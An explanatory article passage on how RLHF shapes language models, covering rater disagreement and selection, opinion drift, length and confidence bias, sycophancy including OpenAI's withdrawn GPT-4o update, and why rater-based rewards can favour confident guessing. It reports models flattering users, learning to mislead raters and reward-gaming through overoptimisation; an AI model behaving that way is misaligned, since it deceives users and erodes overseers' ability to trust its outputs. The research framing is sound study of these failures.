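Raters' choices can also conflict because their instructions differ. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response with comparisons in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. To reduce such errors, the researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. For one of these models, judging responses by the low end of the range cut the share of pairs in which the harmful response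 scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

InstructGPT's training and evaluation conflicted in a similar way. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

### The people who rated InstructGPT

OpenAI recruited its raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It screened candidates with a four-part test. It measured how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank outputs, aiming for at least 75% agreement on both. It also graded their written answers to sensitive prompts, aiming for an average of 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The test therefore selected people whose judgments resembled the researchers'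 own. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects their preferences as well as the raters'.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. Because about half the raters didn't respond, these figures are only a rough guide to the whole group.

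The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not make the raters more uniform. OpenAI's researchers had agreed 73% of the time in the earlier project on summaries. At 72.6% agreement, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual rater at most about 84% of the time. Most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so for those it is impossible to tell from the training data where raters would have disagreed.

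To test whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for those outside them. The small drop suggests that the reward model learned preferences the whole team shared, which fits the finding that the separate group of raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. But all five groups went through the same hiring process, so the test provides little evidence about the preferences of, for example, retired people or people who don't speak English.

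### Opinions before and after fine-tuning

If RLHF amplifies majority preferences among a particular group of raters, its effects should show up in how models answer questions of opinion. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to nine models, including several versions of GPT-3. They compared the probability each model gave each option with the share of respondents who chose it. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and a near miss (such as "a fair amount" for "a great deal") lowers the score less than an opposite answer. The table compares the base model with text-davinci-003, a later version trained with RLHF.

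| Survey group | GPT-3 (base model) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The table shows that similarity fell for every group, but about twice as far for very conservative people as for liberals. This differs slightly from the usual summary, which is that human feedback moved the models toward liberal, educated and wealthy people. The general fall seems to have happened mainly because text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99. For instance, it gave approval of Joe Biden a probability above 99%, while real Democrats were more divided. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with only the most common answer in each group, it matched liberals and moderates well. The 70–30 example leads us to expect this concentration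 when β is small.

The political tilt probably has other causes besides reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF, yet that model's answers were also closer to those of liberals (0.767) than of very conservative people (0.734). The tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, stayed close to the base models. The tilt is also hard to trace to the raters. The InstructGPT raters were well educated, like the groups that OpenAI's models matched best, but few of those surveyed were American. OpenAI has not published who rated outputs for its commercial models. The study also used multiple-choice questions about US issues, so the results may not carry over to the open-ended answers that people usually want from a chatbot.

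### Confidence and length

Raters can also agree and still reward the wrong thing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important, and another group to mark specific errors in the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

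The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write in a cautious or an authoritative way, and checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. Leaving out refusals, they compared the share of outputs in which each group found factual errors:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

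Crowdworkers marked errors in cautious outputs more than half as often as the researchers did, but less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones. The researchers' two figures, 20.3% and 24.6%, are each based on about 60 outputs, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much too large to be explained that way.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may also sound more confident. They have weaker evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same level of quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this result preliminary.

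The evidence on length is closer to causal. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and reproduced most of RLHF's improvements over supervised fine-tuning in three settings. Raters are only partly responsible for the bias toward length. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem, which is sensible if longer answers contain more useful information. Singhal traces most of the bias to reward models, which easily pick it up from the comparisons, as Gao's team had suggested. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also reports a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 outputs from a supervised fine-tuned model.

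### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward a model for telling people what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF and found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the best predictors of which response raters chose. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

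Agreeing with users is often appropriate, though, because they are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points; the rest were tied. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The datasets differed most on invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points and Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against it.

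Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly supports the idea that human feedback teaches flattery. But optimisation can turn a weak preference in the data into a strong tendency in the model. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. If two responses were equally likely before training and differed only in agreement, the ideal solution at β = 0.2 would choose the more agreeable one about 85% of the time. That assumption is extreme, but the example shows why a small gap in the data isn't reassuring by itself.

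Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this amplification happens. In the ideal solution, agreement with false beliefs increases if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. When β is small, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can be enough, even if most agreeing responses score poorly. The size of the increase also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the original model agrees, so a model that almost always corrects a certain mistake will change little. In the paper's experiments, reward models often favoured agreement. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising.

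On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its assessment early and does not say how much each change contributed.

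OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. Those users were judging single answers, and a pleasant answer can still be bad advice. A reward can also discourage flattery, as the main reward signal had been doing by OpenAI's account.

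### Better instructions, raters and principles

Companies could try to fix these problems by changing how they collect ratings, with clearer instructions, expert raters and written principles. Instructions do change what raters reward, but they can have unwanted effects and don't guarantee careful work. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who had first checked outputs for listed errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed the unknown factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. Hosking's crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but still missed most of the errors that the researchers found.

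The support for expert raters is more indirect. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated raters but did not test this. Their own checks show that careful readers can find many errors that crowdworkers miss. In the GPT-4o case, experts noticed something that users' ratings had not shown, and OpenAI overruled them. OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention, and that such concerns can block a release even when the numbers look good.

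OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but it did not prevent the GPT-4o failure. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI concludes that stating its goals is not enough without good tests of whether the model meets them.

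Principles can worsen inappropriate agreement when a language model applies them in place of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. They then trained a small model on scores from a judge instructed either to emphasise or to play down these values. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising them led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and randomly chosen values moved the model in both directions, so the result is more a warning about careless wording than about principles in general.

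Community Alignment shows almost no preference for agreement, which suggests that the choice of raters and the way companies question them can affect this preference, though its prompts also differed from those in the other datasets. Better raters would still disagree about many things, and a single reward model would average their views. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, but note that someone would still have to decide which groups to represent, and that each group's model could affect people outside the group.

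## Why RLHF is described as training hallucinations

RLHF is described as training hallucinations in a broad sense of the word, which covers all of a language model's output because the model produces true and false text in the same way. RLHF raises the probability of the outputs that raters tend to like, so it trains the model to produce the hallucinations that people accept.

The phrase seems to be informal and has no obvious author. The best-known version of its main premise comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who posted it on X in December 2023 while working at the company. Karpathy wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do" (LLMs are large language models) and called the models "dream machines", in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. In Karpathy's account, a prompt starts the dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents guides it, and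 the result is usually useful. He argued that people say "hallucination" only when the dream strays into factual error, even though the process is the same. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports that he contrasted language models with search engines, which do not dream and so can only return what already exists.

Other writers have made the same point. *On Chat AI and BS*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, compares a language model to a person who constantly hallucinates oases in a desert that has a few real ones. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati is more guarded, and told Scientific American for its article *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* that all computer-generated creativity is hallucination "to some extent".

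Karpathy was writing about language models in general. Describing RLHF as "training hallucinations" vividly conveys that the model trains on its own text, whereas in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) it trains on text that people wrote.

The description "training hallucinations" would fit many other kinds of training equally well. Suppose a developer trained a model on sums and rewarded only the answers that a calculator confirmed. Every rewarded answer would be correct, but the model would still be learning from text it had made up, so the description would apply. We therefore can't tell from the phrase whether training will make a model more accurate.

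### True and false outputs

People who complain about hallucinations usually mean false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) quotes a dictionary definition that limits the word to responses that are "plausible but false or misleading". Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 factual questions correctly before RLHF and 90 afterwards, and states every answer as fact. Its hallucinations fall from 60 to 10 in this narrow sense, but the broad sense counts all 100 answers as hallucinations both times, so it doesn't reflect the improvement.

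Karpathy accepted much of this objection. According to Neowin's *Bug or a feature?*, he said that people want an assistant such as ChatGPT not to hallucinate, and that assistants do have a problem that developers should fix. Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quotes, objects even to calling any mistake a hallucination. He says the term first described a strange and mostly non-human kind of behaviour, and that this broader use has made it "nearly worthless".

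GPT-3 scored far higher on WebQuestions than chance could produce, although the broad sense of "hallucination" can suggest that true outputs are lucky accidents. The model drew right and wrong answers by the same process, but from probabilities that contained a good deal of information about the world.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines hallucination in a way that keeps part of Karpathy's point. It distinguishes text that has support, such as a retrieved document or an explicit calculation, from text that comes only from the model's learned patterns. Both kinds are necessary, and a model hallucinates when it presents the second kind as the first. By this definition, a frog story is harmless because nobody takes it as evidence. InstructGPT's claim that some experts recommend eating socks after meditating is a hallucination because it cites support that doesn't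 exist. A guessed birthday presented as established fact would also be a hallucination, even if it turned out to be right. RLHF could help with this kind of failure, since raters could reward a model for marking its guesses as guesses.

### What the reward can reveal about truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, of the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that "bullshit" describes these outputs better than "hallucination". They use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech made without concern for whether it is true. They point out that hallucination is a failure of perception, which language models don't have. In a later Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they say that human trainers judge whether outputs are sensible speech, but that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true.

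Saying that RLHF trains hallucinations goes too far. OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT raters covered truthfulness as well as helpfulness, and Sharma's team found that the raters behind Anthropic's dataset tended to prefer truthful responses. Raters mark down errors they notice, so the reward carries some information about truth. How much depends on how often they notice errors and on what else differs between the outputs.

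Suppose two answers differ only in that one contains an invented date. A fifth of raters notice and choose the accurate answer, while the others choose at random. The accurate answer then wins 60% of comparisons (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If the SFT model produces the two equally often, the ideal solution at β = 0.2 gives the accurate one a probability of 88%, so a weak signal about truth can have a large effect. But suppose the false answer also reads better, and 70% of the raters who miss the error prefer it. The accurate answer now wins only 44% of comparisons, and its probability falls to 23%. Training has made the false answer more common, even though every rater who noticed the error chose the accurate one.

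The reward model also has to detect errors in outputs that no rater has seen, which it can do only if its training lets it distinguish true statements from false ones. InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than the largest language model it scored, so it probably encoded fewer facts.

### Imitating people who know more

A separate claim, which uses "hallucination" in its narrow sense, is that fine-tuning can teach a model to state falsehoods and that SFT is mostly to blame. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the researchers who measured overoptimisation, made this case in an April 2023 talk at UC Berkeley. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* includes a recording.

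According to The Decoder's summary of his argument, a base model already holds many facts from its original training. If a demonstration gives "sci-fi" as the genre of Star Wars, the model probably has that fact already, so it learns to answer such questions correctly. Another demonstration might give the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model lacks that fact, the demonstration teaches it to make up a title, even though the title in the demonstration is correct. The people who write demonstrations can't easily avoid this, because they usually don't know which facts the model has.

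A little probability theory explains why good imitation leads to confident guessing. Suppose that raters write short biographies and look up each date of birth. Let h stand for the facts that a rater has looked up and the model lacks. The model's best prediction of the rater's text x is

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

where the sum runs over every possibility for h. P(h) is the probability that the model gives to each possibility, and P(x | h) is the probability that the rater would write x after looking up h. Sampling from P(x) gives the same results as drawing a date at random from P(h) and then writing as a person would who had just found that date in a reference book. The result is an exact date in a confident sentence. Imitating the raters more closely would not help, because the raters really were confident.

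The same thing can happen with skills. When a person does a sum mentally and writes down only the answer, a model that is worse at arithmetic learns to skip the intermediate steps too. Conversely, if a demonstrator doesn't know something that the model does, imitation teaches the model to leave it out.

Some experimental evidence supports the argument. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. This fits the idea that a model first learns how to answer and then, with more training, learns to answer without knowing the facts. OpenAI's 16 passes over the InstructGPT demonstrations might have been enough for the second effect to occur.

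Schulman sees reinforcement learning as a correction. Demonstrations can show a model how to express uncertainty or challenge a false premise, but not when to do so, because that depends on what the model has learned. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so dates it learned well tend to score highly, and invented ones score badly if raters catch them. According to Schulman, language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question, so training could link expressions of uncertainty to that estimate. This correction depends on training on the model's own inventions, which the phrase "training hallucinations" makes sound like a defect.

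He also described three obstacles. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and in an extreme case the only error is one line in a hundred lines of code. Raters may lack the information to check a claim, so they reward what sounds right. The reward model learns which of two answers is better, but the gap between their scores may be only weakly related to how serious an error is.

### Why good prediction produces errors

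Base models fabricate information before any fine-tuning, because the people who wrote their training text knew things the models don't. Kalai, Nachum and their colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, proved that some errors should be expected even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing text with the easier task of judging whether a finished output is valid.

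Divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of outputs in each. The test for the easier task draws half its examples from the training text and half at random from E. A base model can take this test if we count an output as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem, in its simplest form, is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

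The error rate is the probability that the model generates an output in E, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test the model gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the outputs it classifies as valid and the share of the training text those outputs make up.

A model that must name the birthday of someone it has no information about gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It is correct about the wrong dates but misclassifies the true one, which gives a misclassification rate of one half. Since it classifies no date as valid, δ is zero. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365,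 or 99.726%.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because people who write about birthdays usually state them. Training to predict text pushes this miscalibration, δ, toward zero. If the model gave a group of outputs too much total probability, scaling it down would improve the model's predictions, so training tends to remove the discrepancy.

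For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to how often each fact appears in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. The full bound is lower because of correction terms, which come to about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and about 1 point for a billion.

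The theorem's bound applies to models that remain calibrated, and RLHF drops the training objective that keeps them calibrated. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorem does not directly address RLHF, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. They describe a system that would never hallucinate because it would use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else.

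Vempala told Scientific American that uncalibrated models might write formulaically and repeat words and phrases more often than a person would. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work in which, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The loss of variety that Kirk's team measured in summaries may be partly a side effect of moving away from calibration, though their experiment did not test for this.

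Different errors also need different remedies. Popular misconceptions come from falsehoods in the training text, but a base model may also give the correct answer a fair probability, which RLHF can then raise. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that have reduced such errors. For a birthday that the model never learned, no date is much more likely than the others, so RLHF can at best favour "I don't know" or a vaguer answer. Other errors come from a weakness in the model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spelled the word out letter by letter reliably counted one.

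### When guessing pays

Even if RLHF can teach a model to admit ignorance, hallucination persists, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

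*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. In a talk about the paper, Vempala calls the desired result "behavioral calibration", meaning that a model abstains whenever its confidence is below the threshold.

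This explanation applies only indirectly to RLHF as OpenAI used it on GPT-3, where the reward came from raters. It applies most directly when a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and uses the same scoring as the reward. Benchmarks can still influence RLHF if developers choose training settings that raise scores. Raters may also have their own reasons to dislike "I don't know", and Hosking's crowdworkers penalised refusals of reasonable requests more than anything else.

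Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, prefers the word "guesses" to "hallucinations". In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he compares a language model to a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin but invents an essay about it, complete with sources, because a tiny chance of being right is better than none. Embarrassment would stop most students from trying this, but it doesn't stop a model. Alexander says that models start out hallucinating all the time, and that companies reduce the rate through later training to a level they consider acceptable.

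Contrary to his account, the original training punishes wrong guesses as well as rewarding right ones, because any probability a model gives to a wrong token is unavailable for the right one. But it doesn't reward the model for abstaining where the writer of the training text did not. He also mentions research in which features associated with deception were active inside a model while it was hallucinating. That would suggest that the model has some internal sign that its answer is unreliable, which Schulman's remedy requires, although the same features might also respond to fiction. The word "guess" is useful because it points to a remedy, which is to make guessing less rewarding, but it doesn't suit a frog story, which isn't an attempt at a right answer.

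With raters, a guess can pay even when it is wrong. Suppose that a model lacks the answer to a question and that its guesses are right 5% of the time. Raters accept right answers, and they also accept wrong ones if they miss the error. An accepted answer earns 1, an error that raters catch earns −1, and "I don't know" earns 0.3. (All these numbers are invented.) If raters catch a fraction q of errors, the average reward for guessing is

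0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × [ (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) ] = 1 − 1.9q

This is more than 0.3 when q is below 0.7/1.9, or about 37%. The last column of the table shows how often the ideal solution would guess when β = 0.2, if the SFT model guesses half the time and the model cannot tell its good guesses from its bad ones.

| Errors that raters catch | Average reward for guessing | Reward for "I don't know" | How often the trained model guesses |
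|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 97% |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 83% |
| 37% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 60% | −0.14 | 0.30 | 10% |
| 100% | −0.90 | 0.30 | 0.2% |

Even if the guesses were never right, the threshold would fall only from 37% to 35%, because nearly all the reward for guessing comes from errors that raters miss. On a benchmark with an answer key, by contrast, every error is caught, so a guess earns a reward only when it is right. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.6 would lower the threshold to 21%, and changing the penalty for a caught error from −1 to −5 would lower it to 12%. Companies can therefore discourage guessing without finding better raters, if they are willing to have their models abstain more often.

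Hosking's comparison of crowdworkers with researchers gives a rough idea of how often raters catch errors in practice. At the rates it implies, a guess in the model's ordinary style would get an average reward of about 0.60, a cautious one −0.08 and an authoritative one 0.83, so training would favour confident guesses over both cautious guesses and admissions of ignorance. OpenAI's raters had passed a screening test and may have caught more errors.

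The share of errors that raters catch can also change during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people typically had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's computer programs and its answers about long passages were correct. They approved more wrong answers after RLHF than before. A model could therefore start training with raters who catch enough errors to discourage guessing, and finish with raters who miss most of its errors.

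## Rater comparisons of GPT-3 with and without RLHF

Rater comparisons are the most direct evidence of whether people prefer a model's output after RLHF, although raters miss errors and often favour long answers. OpenAI ran these comparisons twice, first on summaries and then on the wide range of requests that customers sent to GPT-3. Both times, the researchers also tested models fine-tuned only on demonstrations, which helps separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

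### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon and colleagues, used small GPT-3-style models and 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the poster. All the models learned to imitate these summaries, and some then went through RLHF, using a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate.

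Part of the RLHF models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. The posts' own summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, and the RLHF models learned to write longer ones within that range. The researchers estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised learning for models with 6.7 billion parameters. After correcting for length, they found that raters still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the posts' own about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than before.

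The improvement also carried over to summarizing news articles, which the models had not been trained to do. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long.

Stiennon's team also saw overoptimisation with human judges, two years before Gao's team measured it with a reward model instead of humans. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With much heavier training, raters liked them less and less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

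The experiment lacks an important comparison between RLHF and supervised training on excellent summaries. Collecting the training data for RLHF took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the researchers could not afford to have raters spend the same effort writing excellent summaries for a supervised model to imitate. RLHF clearly beat imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but imitation of better ones might also have done much better.

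### How OpenAI compared the InstructGPT models

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They split the prompts by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test data. The test set had 3,196 prompts, an average of 1.81 per customer, which implies nearly 1,800 customers.

At each size, the researchers tested five versions of the model:

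1. GPT-3 with only the customer's prompt.
2. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which is a fixed passage of worked examples placed before the customer's prompt to get the model to follow instructions.
3. The SFT model, trained on demonstrations.
4. The PPO model, trained with reinforcement learning against the reward model.
5. The PPO-ptx model (InstructGPT), which also kept practising on GPT-3's original training text.

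Two of the researchers competed to write the few-shot prompt. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted two candidates. The winning prompt was the one that gave GPT-3's outputs the highest average reward model score.

Raters compared each version's outputs with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which the researchers chose as a common baseline because its performance was near the middle. Raters also compared some versions directly with each other. For borderline cases, the researchers suggested that raters ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help with the task.

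### How much each step contributed

The table shows how often raters preferred 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other models of the same size. The last two models are versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. The margins are 95% confidence intervals. The last column converts each percentage into a gap in score using the reward model's formula. A gap of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time.

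| Opponent | Raters preferred InstructGPT | Equivalent score gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% (±4) | 0.90 |
| SFT model | 73.4% (±2) | 1.01 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% (±4) | 1.27 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% (±4) | 1.32 |

The score gaps can be added and subtracted if raters' preferences fit a single scale. On that assumption, the few-shot prompt closed 0.84 of the 1.73 points between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, nearly half, without additional training. SFT closed about 0.72 points, roughly two fifths, and reinforcement learning closed the remaining 1.01.

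These estimates are rough. They place the SFT model slightly below GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, whereas Ouyang and colleagues rank it above, based on comparisons with the common opponent. The margins of error are wide enough to allow either order. The assumption of a single scale is also doubtful. Raters preferred FLAN to the SFT model 29.8% of the time and T0 to the SFT model 26.8% of the time, while they preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. On a single scale, InstructGPT would therefore beat FLAN 87% of the time and T0 88% of the time, but its direct win rates were 78% and 79%.

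The 85% figure overstates what RLHF contributed, because it compares InstructGPT with a model that was neither trained on demonstrations nor given examples in its prompt. The 73.4% win rate over the SFT model comes closest to measuring the effect of reinforcement learning alone, which is still large. Adding the original training text during reinforcement learning made little difference to raters' preferences.

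Raters also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times as large. Ouyang and colleagues report that this held even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. On requests from OpenAI's customers, then, training a model to follow instructions improved raters' opinion of its output more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

But the smaller model was not more capable in general. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 55%, while the large GPT-3 scored 78%. The smaller model was also much worse at translating French. The reward model used to train it had 6 billion parameters, so the smaller model's success depended partly on a network several times its size.

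The raters' more specific judgments suggest that InstructGPT's advantage went beyond a pleasant tone. It was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the right task and to obey explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. It also invented fewer details when working from a given text. The same kind of rater made these judgments, but checking whether an answer has two paragraphs depends much less on taste than judging whether it is good.

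### Was the SFT model a fair comparison?

The comparison between InstructGPT and the SFT model does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models were not trained on the same requests. Raters wrote 89% of the 12,725 prompts used for SFT. Customers wrote 80% of the 33,207 prompts used for the reward model and all 31,144 of those used for reinforcement learning. Since customers also wrote the test prompts, InstructGPT was trained on far more requests like those in the test.

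The raters' own prompts also differed from the customers' prompts. Many combined one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers produced multiple training prompts from the same instruction by changing the examples. The raters' prompts averaged 437 tokens and their answers 38, compared with 153 and 88 for the customers' prompts in the SFT data. The SFT model had therefore learned mainly from short answers to long prompts, while the test prompts averaged 115 tokens and mostly asked for some form of writing.

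Some of the 1.01-point gain may therefore come from more relevant data, which would also have helped an SFT model. To find out how much, OpenAI would have needed to pay raters to write good answers to tens of thousands of customer prompts and then train a model on them. Stiennon's team could not afford a very similar comparison. Writing an answer usually takes longer than ranking a few, so comparisons might still be cheaper even if demonstrations worked equally well.

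Raters also judged a different SFT model from the one that reinforcement learning started from. The model they judged had made 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the starting model had made only two, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues tried several starting points and found that the results did not depend much on the choice, so this mismatch probably matters less than the difference in prompts.

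Some evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that comparisons have an inherent advantage over demonstrations. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that training Anthropic's models on ranked preferences worked much better than imitation, and that results often improved faster with model size. The experiment did not use GPT-3, so it does not show how much an SFT version of GPT-3 would have gained from more demonstrations.

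### Training on public instruction datasets

The researchers tested whether any training on instructions would have improved GPT-3 just as much by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model on two datasets, FLAN and T0. Both consist of standard language tasks, such as classifying a text or answering a question about it, with an instruction for each task. The researchers used up to about a million examples from each dataset, far more than the 13,000 or so used for SFT.

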